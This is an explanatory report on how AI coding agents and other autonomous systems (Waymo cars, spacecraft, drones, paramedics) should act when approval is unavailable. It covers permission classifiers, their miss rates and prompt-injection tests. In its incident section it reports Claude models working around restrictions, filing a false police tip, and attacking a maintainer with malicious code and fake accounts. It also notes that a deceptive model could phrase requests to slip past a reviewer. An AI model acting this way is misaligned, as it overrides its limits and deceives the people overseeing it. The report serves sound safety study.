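In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing Manual mode as the default with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions a user starts in a terminal now open in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting prevents it.

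Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without review, and sends most other actions to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, changing live production systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or merging code that no human has approved. These rules suit the engineer's problem better than a sandbox, because they would protect the backups wherever she kept them.

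Users can add their own rules, and a rule that forbids something applies in every mode. They can also tell Claude to wait for their review before it deploys anything. The classifier then blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. However, the classifier finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so a restriction given in the evening could disappear by three in the morning. Anthropic therefore recommends a formal rule for any restriction that must hold.

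Permission given in conversation is narrower. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the exact branch of code the agent may overwrite. The permission normally covers one action, unless the user makes clear that it is standing permission.

### Runs with nobody to ask

When a user has started a session and walked away, an unanswered request holds up the work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that such restrictions often make long background sessions in Codex impossible. The first Electric Elves had the same fault. Both companies now offer several other ways to handle an action that needs approval:

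| Setting | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The agent stops and asks the user |
| Claude Code, unattended run with no mode set | Claude Code refuses it unless the user approved it in advance |
| Claude Code, "dontAsk" mode | Claude Code refuses it unless the user approved it in advance |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier allows or blocks it |
| Codex, approval on request | The agent stops and asks the user |
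| Codex, approval set to "never" | The agent doesn't ask, and does what it can inside the sandbox |
| Codex, Auto-review | A reviewing agent allows or denies it |
| Either product with its checks switched off | Nearly everything runs at once |

When an agent's settings refuse unapproved actions, getting no answer has the same effect as being told no. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode also blocks the tool the agent normally uses to ask the user questions, so the session never waits for input. Anthropic suggests this mode for automated jobs whose owner has defined in advance what Claude may do.

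This is predelegation with a scope but no trigger or expiry. If the engineer writes a rule that allows the command for renting storage, the rule applies at any hour, no matter how much disk space is left. If she doesn't write one, Claude Code refuses the command and the disk fills at four.

The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. In an attended session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so Claude Code leaves the action blocked and lets Claude keep working. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

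Stopping leaves the job half done, perhaps with the shop's records split between two servers. Carrying on lets the agent finish whatever the refusals don't affect, but it also gives the agent all night to keep looking for something the reviewer will approve.

These settings change quickly. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a developer's guide from late August, reports that OpenAI had recently removed a shortcut that many people's scripts used to run Codex without prompts, and had retired a policy of asking before any untrusted command. A script that ran safely overnight in June might fail or behave differently in September, so the engineer should rerun her tests after each update.

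### A second model in the user's place

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewing agent, along with a compact record of the conversation and tool results. The reviewer can look things up but can't change anything. It may approve low- and medium-risk actions, may approve high-risk ones only with enough evidence that the user authorised them, and denies critical-risk ones.

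If the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the first agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask. If the reviewer fails or times out, Codex sensibly blocks the action too, but tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so an approval step can become an obstacle to get past. They argue that a separate reviewer whose only job is to judge the request has less of that pressure, and that developers can test it on its own.

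When Claude Code itself sends a request to its classifier, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the results that tools returned. This keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't see the disk reading that the engineer's permission depends on, unless she sets up extra software to supply it. Without that software, it could confirm that she allowed the agent to rent storage when free space is below 5 percent, but not that free space is actually that low.

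The classifier also checks work that Claude passes to other agents. It reviews the assignment before the other agent starts, then each of that agent's actions, and finally its report. Eisenhower similarly insisted on approving any further delegation by his commanders.

Live authority has to come from a person, so a reviewing model doesn't provide it. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In effect, the reviewer interprets the authority the user gave earlier and a policy the product's maker wrote. Users can change parts of that policy, but those who have never opened it have delegated on terms they haven't read.

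Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the sandbox covered 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask a person three times. If the user had been asleep, only those three questions would have gone unanswered, though they were probably among the harder ones.

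### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Both makers have published error rates for their reviewers. The technology blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures from March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test. An "overeager" action goes further than the user wanted.

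| What the reviewer had to catch | Product | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| A dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | Claude Code | 11% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% |
| 142 overreaching actions after ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 81% |

The last figure differs sharply from the others, but it comes from different tasks. The command in the 1,053 sessions was plainly dangerous, whereas the stress test used 128 requests that varied in how clearly the user had described the job, how many things the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Code took 253 actions in response. A stronger Claude model, with human checks, judged that 142 of them exceeded the user's authority. Auto mode had stopped only 27 of those, along with 22 of the 111 acceptable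 actions.

The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately ambiguous cases, so 81 percent isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary sessions. But a note written at bedtime about events that haven't happened yet is likely to be ambiguous too, which makes this the most relevant of the five results for an absent principal. The 17 percent comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

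The March figures illustrate the always/never dilemma. Used alone, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls, or about 850. The full system flagged only 0.4 percent of the calls, or about 40, but missed 17 percent of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more unwanted actions in exchange for far fewer needless stops, which is easier to justify when a user is there to notice the unwanted actions.

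Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 professional testers it hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it swapped one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. Neither caught the remaining 110, about one in ten. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

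This is good evidence that a classifier reviews actions better than a person who has been approving them for hours. But the testers were working on someone else's project, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Data from real use also support the finding. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

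When the principal is asleep, no tired human is available to approve actions, so the classifier has to be compared with refusing every action she hasn't approved in advance. Refusal blocks all the dangerous commands, so a classifier that misses one in ten is worth using only if the useful work it allows outweighs the harm from those it misses. That may well be true for renting storage, but it is hard to see how it could be for deleting the backups.

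Reviewers also have to handle prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The classifier contributed little to that first result, since only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with the checks off. Auto-review made a bigger difference, since without it, in Codex's full-access mode, 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the figure for Auto-review may be out of date.

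Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could word a request to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never checks. These error rates also don't measure what an agent does after it has asked a person a question and gone six hours without a reply.

### How closely users supervise

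Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, but the study with paid testers suggests that many people have stopped reading them. When Claude presents a plan for the whole job, users reject it 39 percent of the time. People seem to give more thought to one decision about the whole job than to fifty about single commands, which is a point in favour of predelegation.

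Many users have already given their agents broad permission to act without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request. Anthropic found that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

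Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They did this because they were tired of being asked, not because they had decided what an agent should do in their absence. The permission they wrote had hardly any limit on its scope and no expiry.

Some companies leave these agents unattended on purpose. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. This review works only if the engineers can spot what went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure and found that they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Users who had never encountered a particular failure also thought it harder to notice than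 users who had.

Mittal and colleagues drew the 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, of which 4,367 described at least one failure. That proportion doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people post about whatever annoyed them, but the posts do show what kinds of failure people encounter. Some agents overstepped their authority and others misreported what they had done. One of the most common failures among the 73 users was an agent that kept using time and computing power without making progress, which an agent left alone overnight can do for eight hours.

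In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, of points where a person or rule could step in before an action in only six, and of ways to recover from a mistake in only two. Companies may have controls that they don't describe, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail instead of a representative sample. Even so, a principal who reads these documents before a night away will learn much more about reviewing an agent's actions than about preventing or undoing its mistakes.

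### What developers tell their models

The settings control what an agent can do. Developers also write instructions about what it should do, and these instructions matter most where no setting applies.

In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule to the Model Spec, its published instructions for its models, that an agent should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to "a consultant operating under a Scope of Work for a client". The agent may act only where the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, intermediate goals and costs. Under a companion rule, it should prefer reversible approaches, minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 but listed no changes concerning this scope.

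The word "implicitly" can be read broadly. An agent could take the engineer's request for a working shop by morning as agreement to spend $40. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives text from tools, files and web pages no authority by default. A statement in a document that the engineer has approved the deletion therefore shouldn't count as approval. This rule doesn't protect against someone who has stolen her password.

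In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic accepts that stopping to wait for a person can lose a lot of time on long tasks, and asks Claude to look for ways to reduce that loss, such as posing the question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. Claude should be most careful just before a destructive action, since a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then. It should also check consequential approvals against other information. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no power to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved.

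This is close to the waiting model in the previous section, where the value of a pause depends on the stakes and on what else the agent can do meanwhile. Anthropic says that auto mode, by contrast, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, except where the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. If the engineer wants Claude to ask questions, she would have to say so in her note.

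The bluntest rule is in the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft released in September 2026. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as a guide for developing the company's models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

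An agent under Microsoft's rule would leave the backups alone even if that meant the migration failed. The rule sets out what the agent may not do, and needing to finish the job is no excuse for breaking it. But failing can also cause harm. An agent that followed the rule perfectly could still let the shop go down because the engineer forgot to authorise a $40 rental.

A written rule is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

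### Agents that worked around restrictions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

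In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Fortune and The Business Times reported that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic built the model and was running it on its own systems, so an ordinary principal who only skims a log should expect to miss things too, especially when the agent's mistake affects a stranger rather than her own files.

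The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a more serious case that month in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cyber-security test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

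The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A principal therefore learns little by asking an agent beforehand what it would do, and has to put a copy in the situation and watch. Even that may mislead. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

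Neither report shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, a combination the engineer's agent wouldn't have. Anthropic's cases are only the known incidents from its own evaluations and internal work, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave elsewhere. The reports do show that a capable model can treat a restriction as a problem to solve when nobody is watching.

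The same pattern has appeared in a milder form in routine work. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The classifier blocked both attempts. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, so they aren't a fair sample of its performance, but in both cases the check that worked was outside the agent trying to finish the job.

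## What should an agent do when it may not act and nobody answers?

An agent that respects its limits will sometimes have no permitted next step and nobody to ask. Whatever it does then, even standing still, is its fallback state. When driverless taxis in San Francisco were unsure about a junction, their fallback was to stop and wait for an answer. In December 2025, so many needed an answer at once that the waiting cars became a problem for the whole city.

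### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits until somebody replies. The assistant can advise the car but doesn't drive it. Waymo added these checks as a precaution early on and found that they worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

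Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.

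Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says dark signals didn't cause all of the stops, because the count includes cars held up by heavy traffic or other people's erratic driving. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they usually got through without incident.

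Some later accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average.

The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still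 on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo himself.

Waymo and the city disagree about some of this. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 p.m., but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it before other crews could get in. Most of the city's reports came between six and eight, after Waymo had suspended rides, but suspending rides didn't free cars that were already stuck.

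Neither set of figures isolates the harm the cars did. Emergency calls were about 40 percent above average that day, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars, and city staff were too busy to record every blocked bus. The most useful missing figure is how long each car blocked traffic, which Waymo declined to give at the March hearing.

### Why a small shortage of staff became a long queue

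Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that 70 people were available during the blackout and each needed 30 seconds per request. Together they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 160 a minute arrived from 5:00, just a seventh more than they could handle, 1,100 would be waiting by 5:55, and the next car to ask would wait nearly eight minutes.

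Waiting cars can also generate more requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suspects that driverless-car companies are generally poor at sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company said in March that it had since created a system for prioritising problems. It also said that the surge had slowed its answers on the first responders' hotline, so people trying to report blocked roads had to wait too.

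One answer is more staff. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. More staff would help with a surge like this one, but wouldn't have helped if the blackout had also taken down the mobile network, because then no car could have reached anyone.

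### Declaring an outage once

Hundreds of cars were sending much the same request, and one person could have answered it for all of them. Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said at the March hearing that in a regionwide outage cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

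This is predelegation with a trigger. Once a person declares the outage, each car in the region may cross dark junctions without sending another request. The permission is narrow because the cars must still treat each junction as a four-way stop. Waymo also set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can act before the queue builds up.

The declaration also makes the question easier to answer. Suppose a car mistakes a lit signal for a dark one once in 10,000 signals, and one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day. On that day, about half the signals that look dark to the car are working, so it is worth asking a person to check. In a district where nine signals in ten have lost power, only about one in 90,000 of the signals that look dark would be working. Asking a person to check is therefore almost worthless during the outage, which is also when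 a person is hardest to reach.

A remote assistant might notice other things, though. On 20 December police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, and a car that crosses without asking has to recognise their signals itself. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There is no evidence that the blackout setting caused this, but the fault would matter most during a blackout, when officers replace the lights and the cars check with remote assistants less often.

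Waymo hasn't said how many requests the new setting removes. The cars need a working connection to receive the declaration, so they still need a fallback for a blackout that cuts that connection.

### What California required afterwards

In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and tell their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's electronic order, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also report when vehicles become immobilised. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

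A state law, SB 1246, followed on 30 September and takes effect in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* says companies will have to tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles and send a technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request, the company can be fined up to $10,000. An earlier version of the bill, described in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026), would have required at least one remote worker for every five passenger cars, or 600 for a fleet of 3,000. SFCTA's summary of the signed law mentions no ratio.

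The Public Utilities Commission did less. Its staff asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions and then, on 14 August, approved an expansion of the company's service. San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority, but September's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) deals with matters such as permits and airports and doesn't list disaster planning among its issues.

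Most of these measures get a person to the car sooner but do much less about how the car behaves until then. The state can now limit the size of a company's fleet for safety reasons, which might prevent some queues. Waymo cut its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and paused service once streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two cars still got into trouble, one of them blocking a flooded junction, but the smaller fleet limited how many could.

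### Spacecraft that lose contact with Earth

Spacecraft engineers have planned for unanswered requests since the early days of planetary exploration. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which counts down and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the onboard computer runs a prepared routine in case something is wrong with the radio, such as switching to a spare receiver or pointing a different antenna at Earth.

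Voyager 2's timer ran for seven days. In early April 1978, while the probe was on its way to Jupiter, controllers neglected to send it a command for a week. On 5 April the computer switched from the main receiver to the backup, but controllers couldn't get through because the backup had a fault that stopped it from following changes in the radio frequency. After 12 hours the computer switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour and then failed for good. The controllers had to wait another seven days for the timer to run out and reselect the backup. On 13 April they reached the probe by calculating the exact frequency the backup could receive, and they communicated with the probe that way for the rest of its mission.

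The timer caused the trouble because it responded as if the radio had broken when engineers on Earth had only forgotten to make contact. It also saved the mission, because it kept trying alternatives instead of settling on one. Afterwards the engineers used predelegation to prepare for a permanent loss of contact. They stored a reduced set of instructions on board so that Voyager 2 could carry out a basic version of its later planetary flybys if the remaining receiver also failed.

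Safe mode is a different protection, which usually starts when the spacecraft detects a fault in itself. The spacecraft stops its scientific work, keeps its power and temperature within limits, turns an antenna towards Earth and waits. Essential functions keep running, including those that let people take over. The New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, and resumed its observations three days later.

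Waiting three days during the flyby would have lost most of what the mission had been sent to observe. For that period, the engineers had programmed the probe to handle a fault as well as it could and resume its planned observations without stopping to call for help. The spacecraft therefore had two fallback states, and the stage of the mission determined which one applied.

### Drones and cars

A drone that loses its radio link can't stop and wait unless it can hover, and then only until its battery runs out, so operators give it a lost-link procedure before take-off. A large drone might keep flying for a short time in case the link returns, then follow a planned route to a holding point, circle there and land. In the United States it may also broadcast transponder code 7400, so that air traffic controllers know it has lost its link and can move other aircraft out of the way. The American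 rule on lost communications also limits what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack.

Many consumer drones fly back to their take-off point within seconds of losing the signal, though the owner can usually set them to hover or land instead. Returning works well over an open field, but not if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved. The software can also fail. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its return plan. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

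For self-driving cars, the engineering body SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car with Level 4 automation must be able to reach this state by itself, whereas Level 3 depends on a person taking over. United Nations rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop.

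The definition doesn't specify how safe the stopping place has to be. Smith has argued for four years that it should set a minimum standard. He thinks a car should arguably count as Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Waymo maintains that a car waiting for advice isn't "stalled" because the driving system remains in control, which may be true but made no difference to the ambulance crew.

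### Is stopping the safe default?

Stopping has advantages. People nearby can predict what a stationary car will do, and an agent that may only stop can't reason its way into doing something worse. After the episodes in which Claude worked around restrictions, a principal has good reason to prefer an agent that gives up too early. Wrongly continuing can also be more dangerous than wrongly stopping. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The ban followed incidents in which the cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

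The case for stopping is strongest before a task begins. A taxi that stops halfway across a junction blocks traffic, unlike one that never leaves the depot, so it makes little sense to call both of them inaction. San Diego's transit operator raised this problem when it objected to Waymo's expansion, warning that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). As The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes, a Waymo car got stranded on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego in November. With the warning lights flashing, it reversed through the lowered barrier to get clear, which was much better than staying on the tracks.

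Moving to a safer place isn't always right either. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safer choice, but the software hadn't detected that she was underneath the car.

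Stopping to wait can also do more harm when many agents do it at once. Drivers can steer around one stationary car, but a dozen along the same street can block it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". A test of one car would probably have made waiting for confirmation look harmless.

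Developers may also favour stopping because the harm it does falls on other people. A company is likely to get more blame for a car that drives into someone than for one that holds up an ambulance. Smith says first responders in cities such as San Francisco are effectively subsidising driverless cars by dealing with them. An agent weighing the harm from waiting should therefore count losses to strangers as well as to its principal.

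So stopping is a safe default only where the situation will stay tolerable without the agent and a person can take over. An agent can often arrange this by asking earlier. A car that expects to need confirmation should ask before it reaches the junction, while it can still pull over. The engineer's agent should have estimated at nine in the evening how much disk space it would need, while she was still awake to approve the storage.

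### A fallback state for the engineer's agent

Suppose the engineer went to bed without writing her note. At 2:50 a.m. the agent asks her about the storage and the backups, and by 3:05 she hasn't replied. It may not rent storage or delete backups. It has copied about half of the shop's records to the new server and has locked the orders table during the copy. The old disk will fill at 4 a.m.

If the agent froze, the lock would stay on and the shop would stop taking orders an hour before the disk filled. The agent should first save a record of what it has done and what remains, on the new server, since the old disk may soon have no room. Then it should release the lock and any job it has claimed that a colleague or another agent could pick up. If the table is partway through a change that would expose customers to wrong data, the agent has to finish or reverse that change before it unlocks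 the table.

An agent should undo half-finished changes only where undoing them is safe. Suppose it has already switched customer logins to a new server. Switching back is harmless if nobody has used the new server, but if thirty customers have changed their passwords there, switching back would lose those new passwords. In that case, the agent should leave the logins on the new server and report that it has done so. Software engineers often pair each step of a long job with a compensating action that reverses it. Before each step, the agent can check whether such an action exists and how long it will remain safe.

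Undoing its own work may solve the agent's immediate problem. If the agent wrote 6 gigabytes of temporary files to the old disk that night, removing them could keep the shop running past four without touching the backups. It should remove only files that its log shows it created and that nothing else has used since, and should not remove a folder just because it looks temporary.

The agent should then send one message that the engineer can act on half asleep, saying that the migration has paused, that the disk will fill at about four, and that renting storage for $40 would prevent this. If she has named a colleague, the agent should send them the message too. Repeating it every minute would make the details harder to find, and if thousands of agents did this during the same outage, they would create another queue like Waymo's. Sending reminders at increasing, slightly random intervals avoids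 this.

The agent should carry on with its harmless duties. It can keep watching the disk, let the nightly backup run if there is room for it, and keep listening for a reply, as a spacecraft in safe mode keeps an antenna pointed at Earth. If the engineer answers at seven, the agent should check the disk and the orders again before doing what she says, because she may be responding to the situation as the agent described it four hours earlier.

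The agent needs permission for these fallback steps too. If its settings refuse every unapproved command, it might be unable to release the lock or remove its own temporary files, which would leave the shop in a worse state than before the job began. The principal should therefore authorise the fallback along with the task, even if she authorises nothing else in advance. She should also make sure that the fallback doesn't depend on whatever has failed. For example, the agent can't save its progress if the disk is full, or make another paid model call if its budget has run out.

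Voyager's faulty backup receiver is a good reason to test all this beforehand. The engineer can run the migration on a copy of the shop, cut the agent off at random moments and see whether customers can still place orders. San Francisco similarly asked regulators to have companies and city agencies rehearse emergencies together and update their plans as fleets grow. A company that runs many agents should test cutting off many of them at once, because a test of one would miss the kind of failure that blocked San Francisco's junctions.

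## How can authority be tied to conditions?

The engineer's note about renting storage contains only a trigger and a scope. A complete conditional grant also specifies how to establish that the trigger has occurred and what the agent must report afterwards. Paramedics in California work under written orders that contain all four.

### Paramedics' standing orders

Paramedics may give some treatments on their own, but for others they need an order from a base hospital, usually by radio or phone. *Communications Failure* (San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office, 2025) lets paramedics give any treatment in the county's protocols without an order if they can't establish or keep voice contact with a base hospital and reasonably judge that a delay could endanger the patient. This permission lasts until contact returns or the patient arrives.

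A busy channel isn't enough evidence of a failure. The paramedic must make reasonable attempts to reach more than one hospital, and must keep trying at the scene or on the way. Other ways to make contact include a mobile phone or a relay through the dispatch centre. As soon as anyone answers, the paramedic must give a spoken report, and the county must receive a written form within 24 hours.

Other counties require more in the report. Under San Mateo County EMS Agency's *Base Hospital Communications* (2026), paramedics must explain in writing why they think the call failed and be ready to show that the treatment was appropriate. If the call failed in an area not known for weak signal, they must also alert the dispatchers and a duty officer, which makes it easier to spot a false claim that a call failed. Tuolumne County's *Advanced Life Support without Base Hospital Contact Report Form* has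 spaces for the patient's condition before and after treatment, so a physician can judge the result as well as the decision.

The counties disagree about whether treatments that need a physician's order are allowed when the call fails. Yolo County EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018) still forbids them. County of SLO EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2017), from San Luis Obispo, permits them if the protocol and the patient's condition call for them and the patient is about to deteriorate. It also counts a call as failed if the hospital answers but has no physician or specially trained nurse free to give orders. Some patients in Yolo may therefore go without a treatment a physician would have ordered, and some in San Luis Obispo may get one a physician would have refused.

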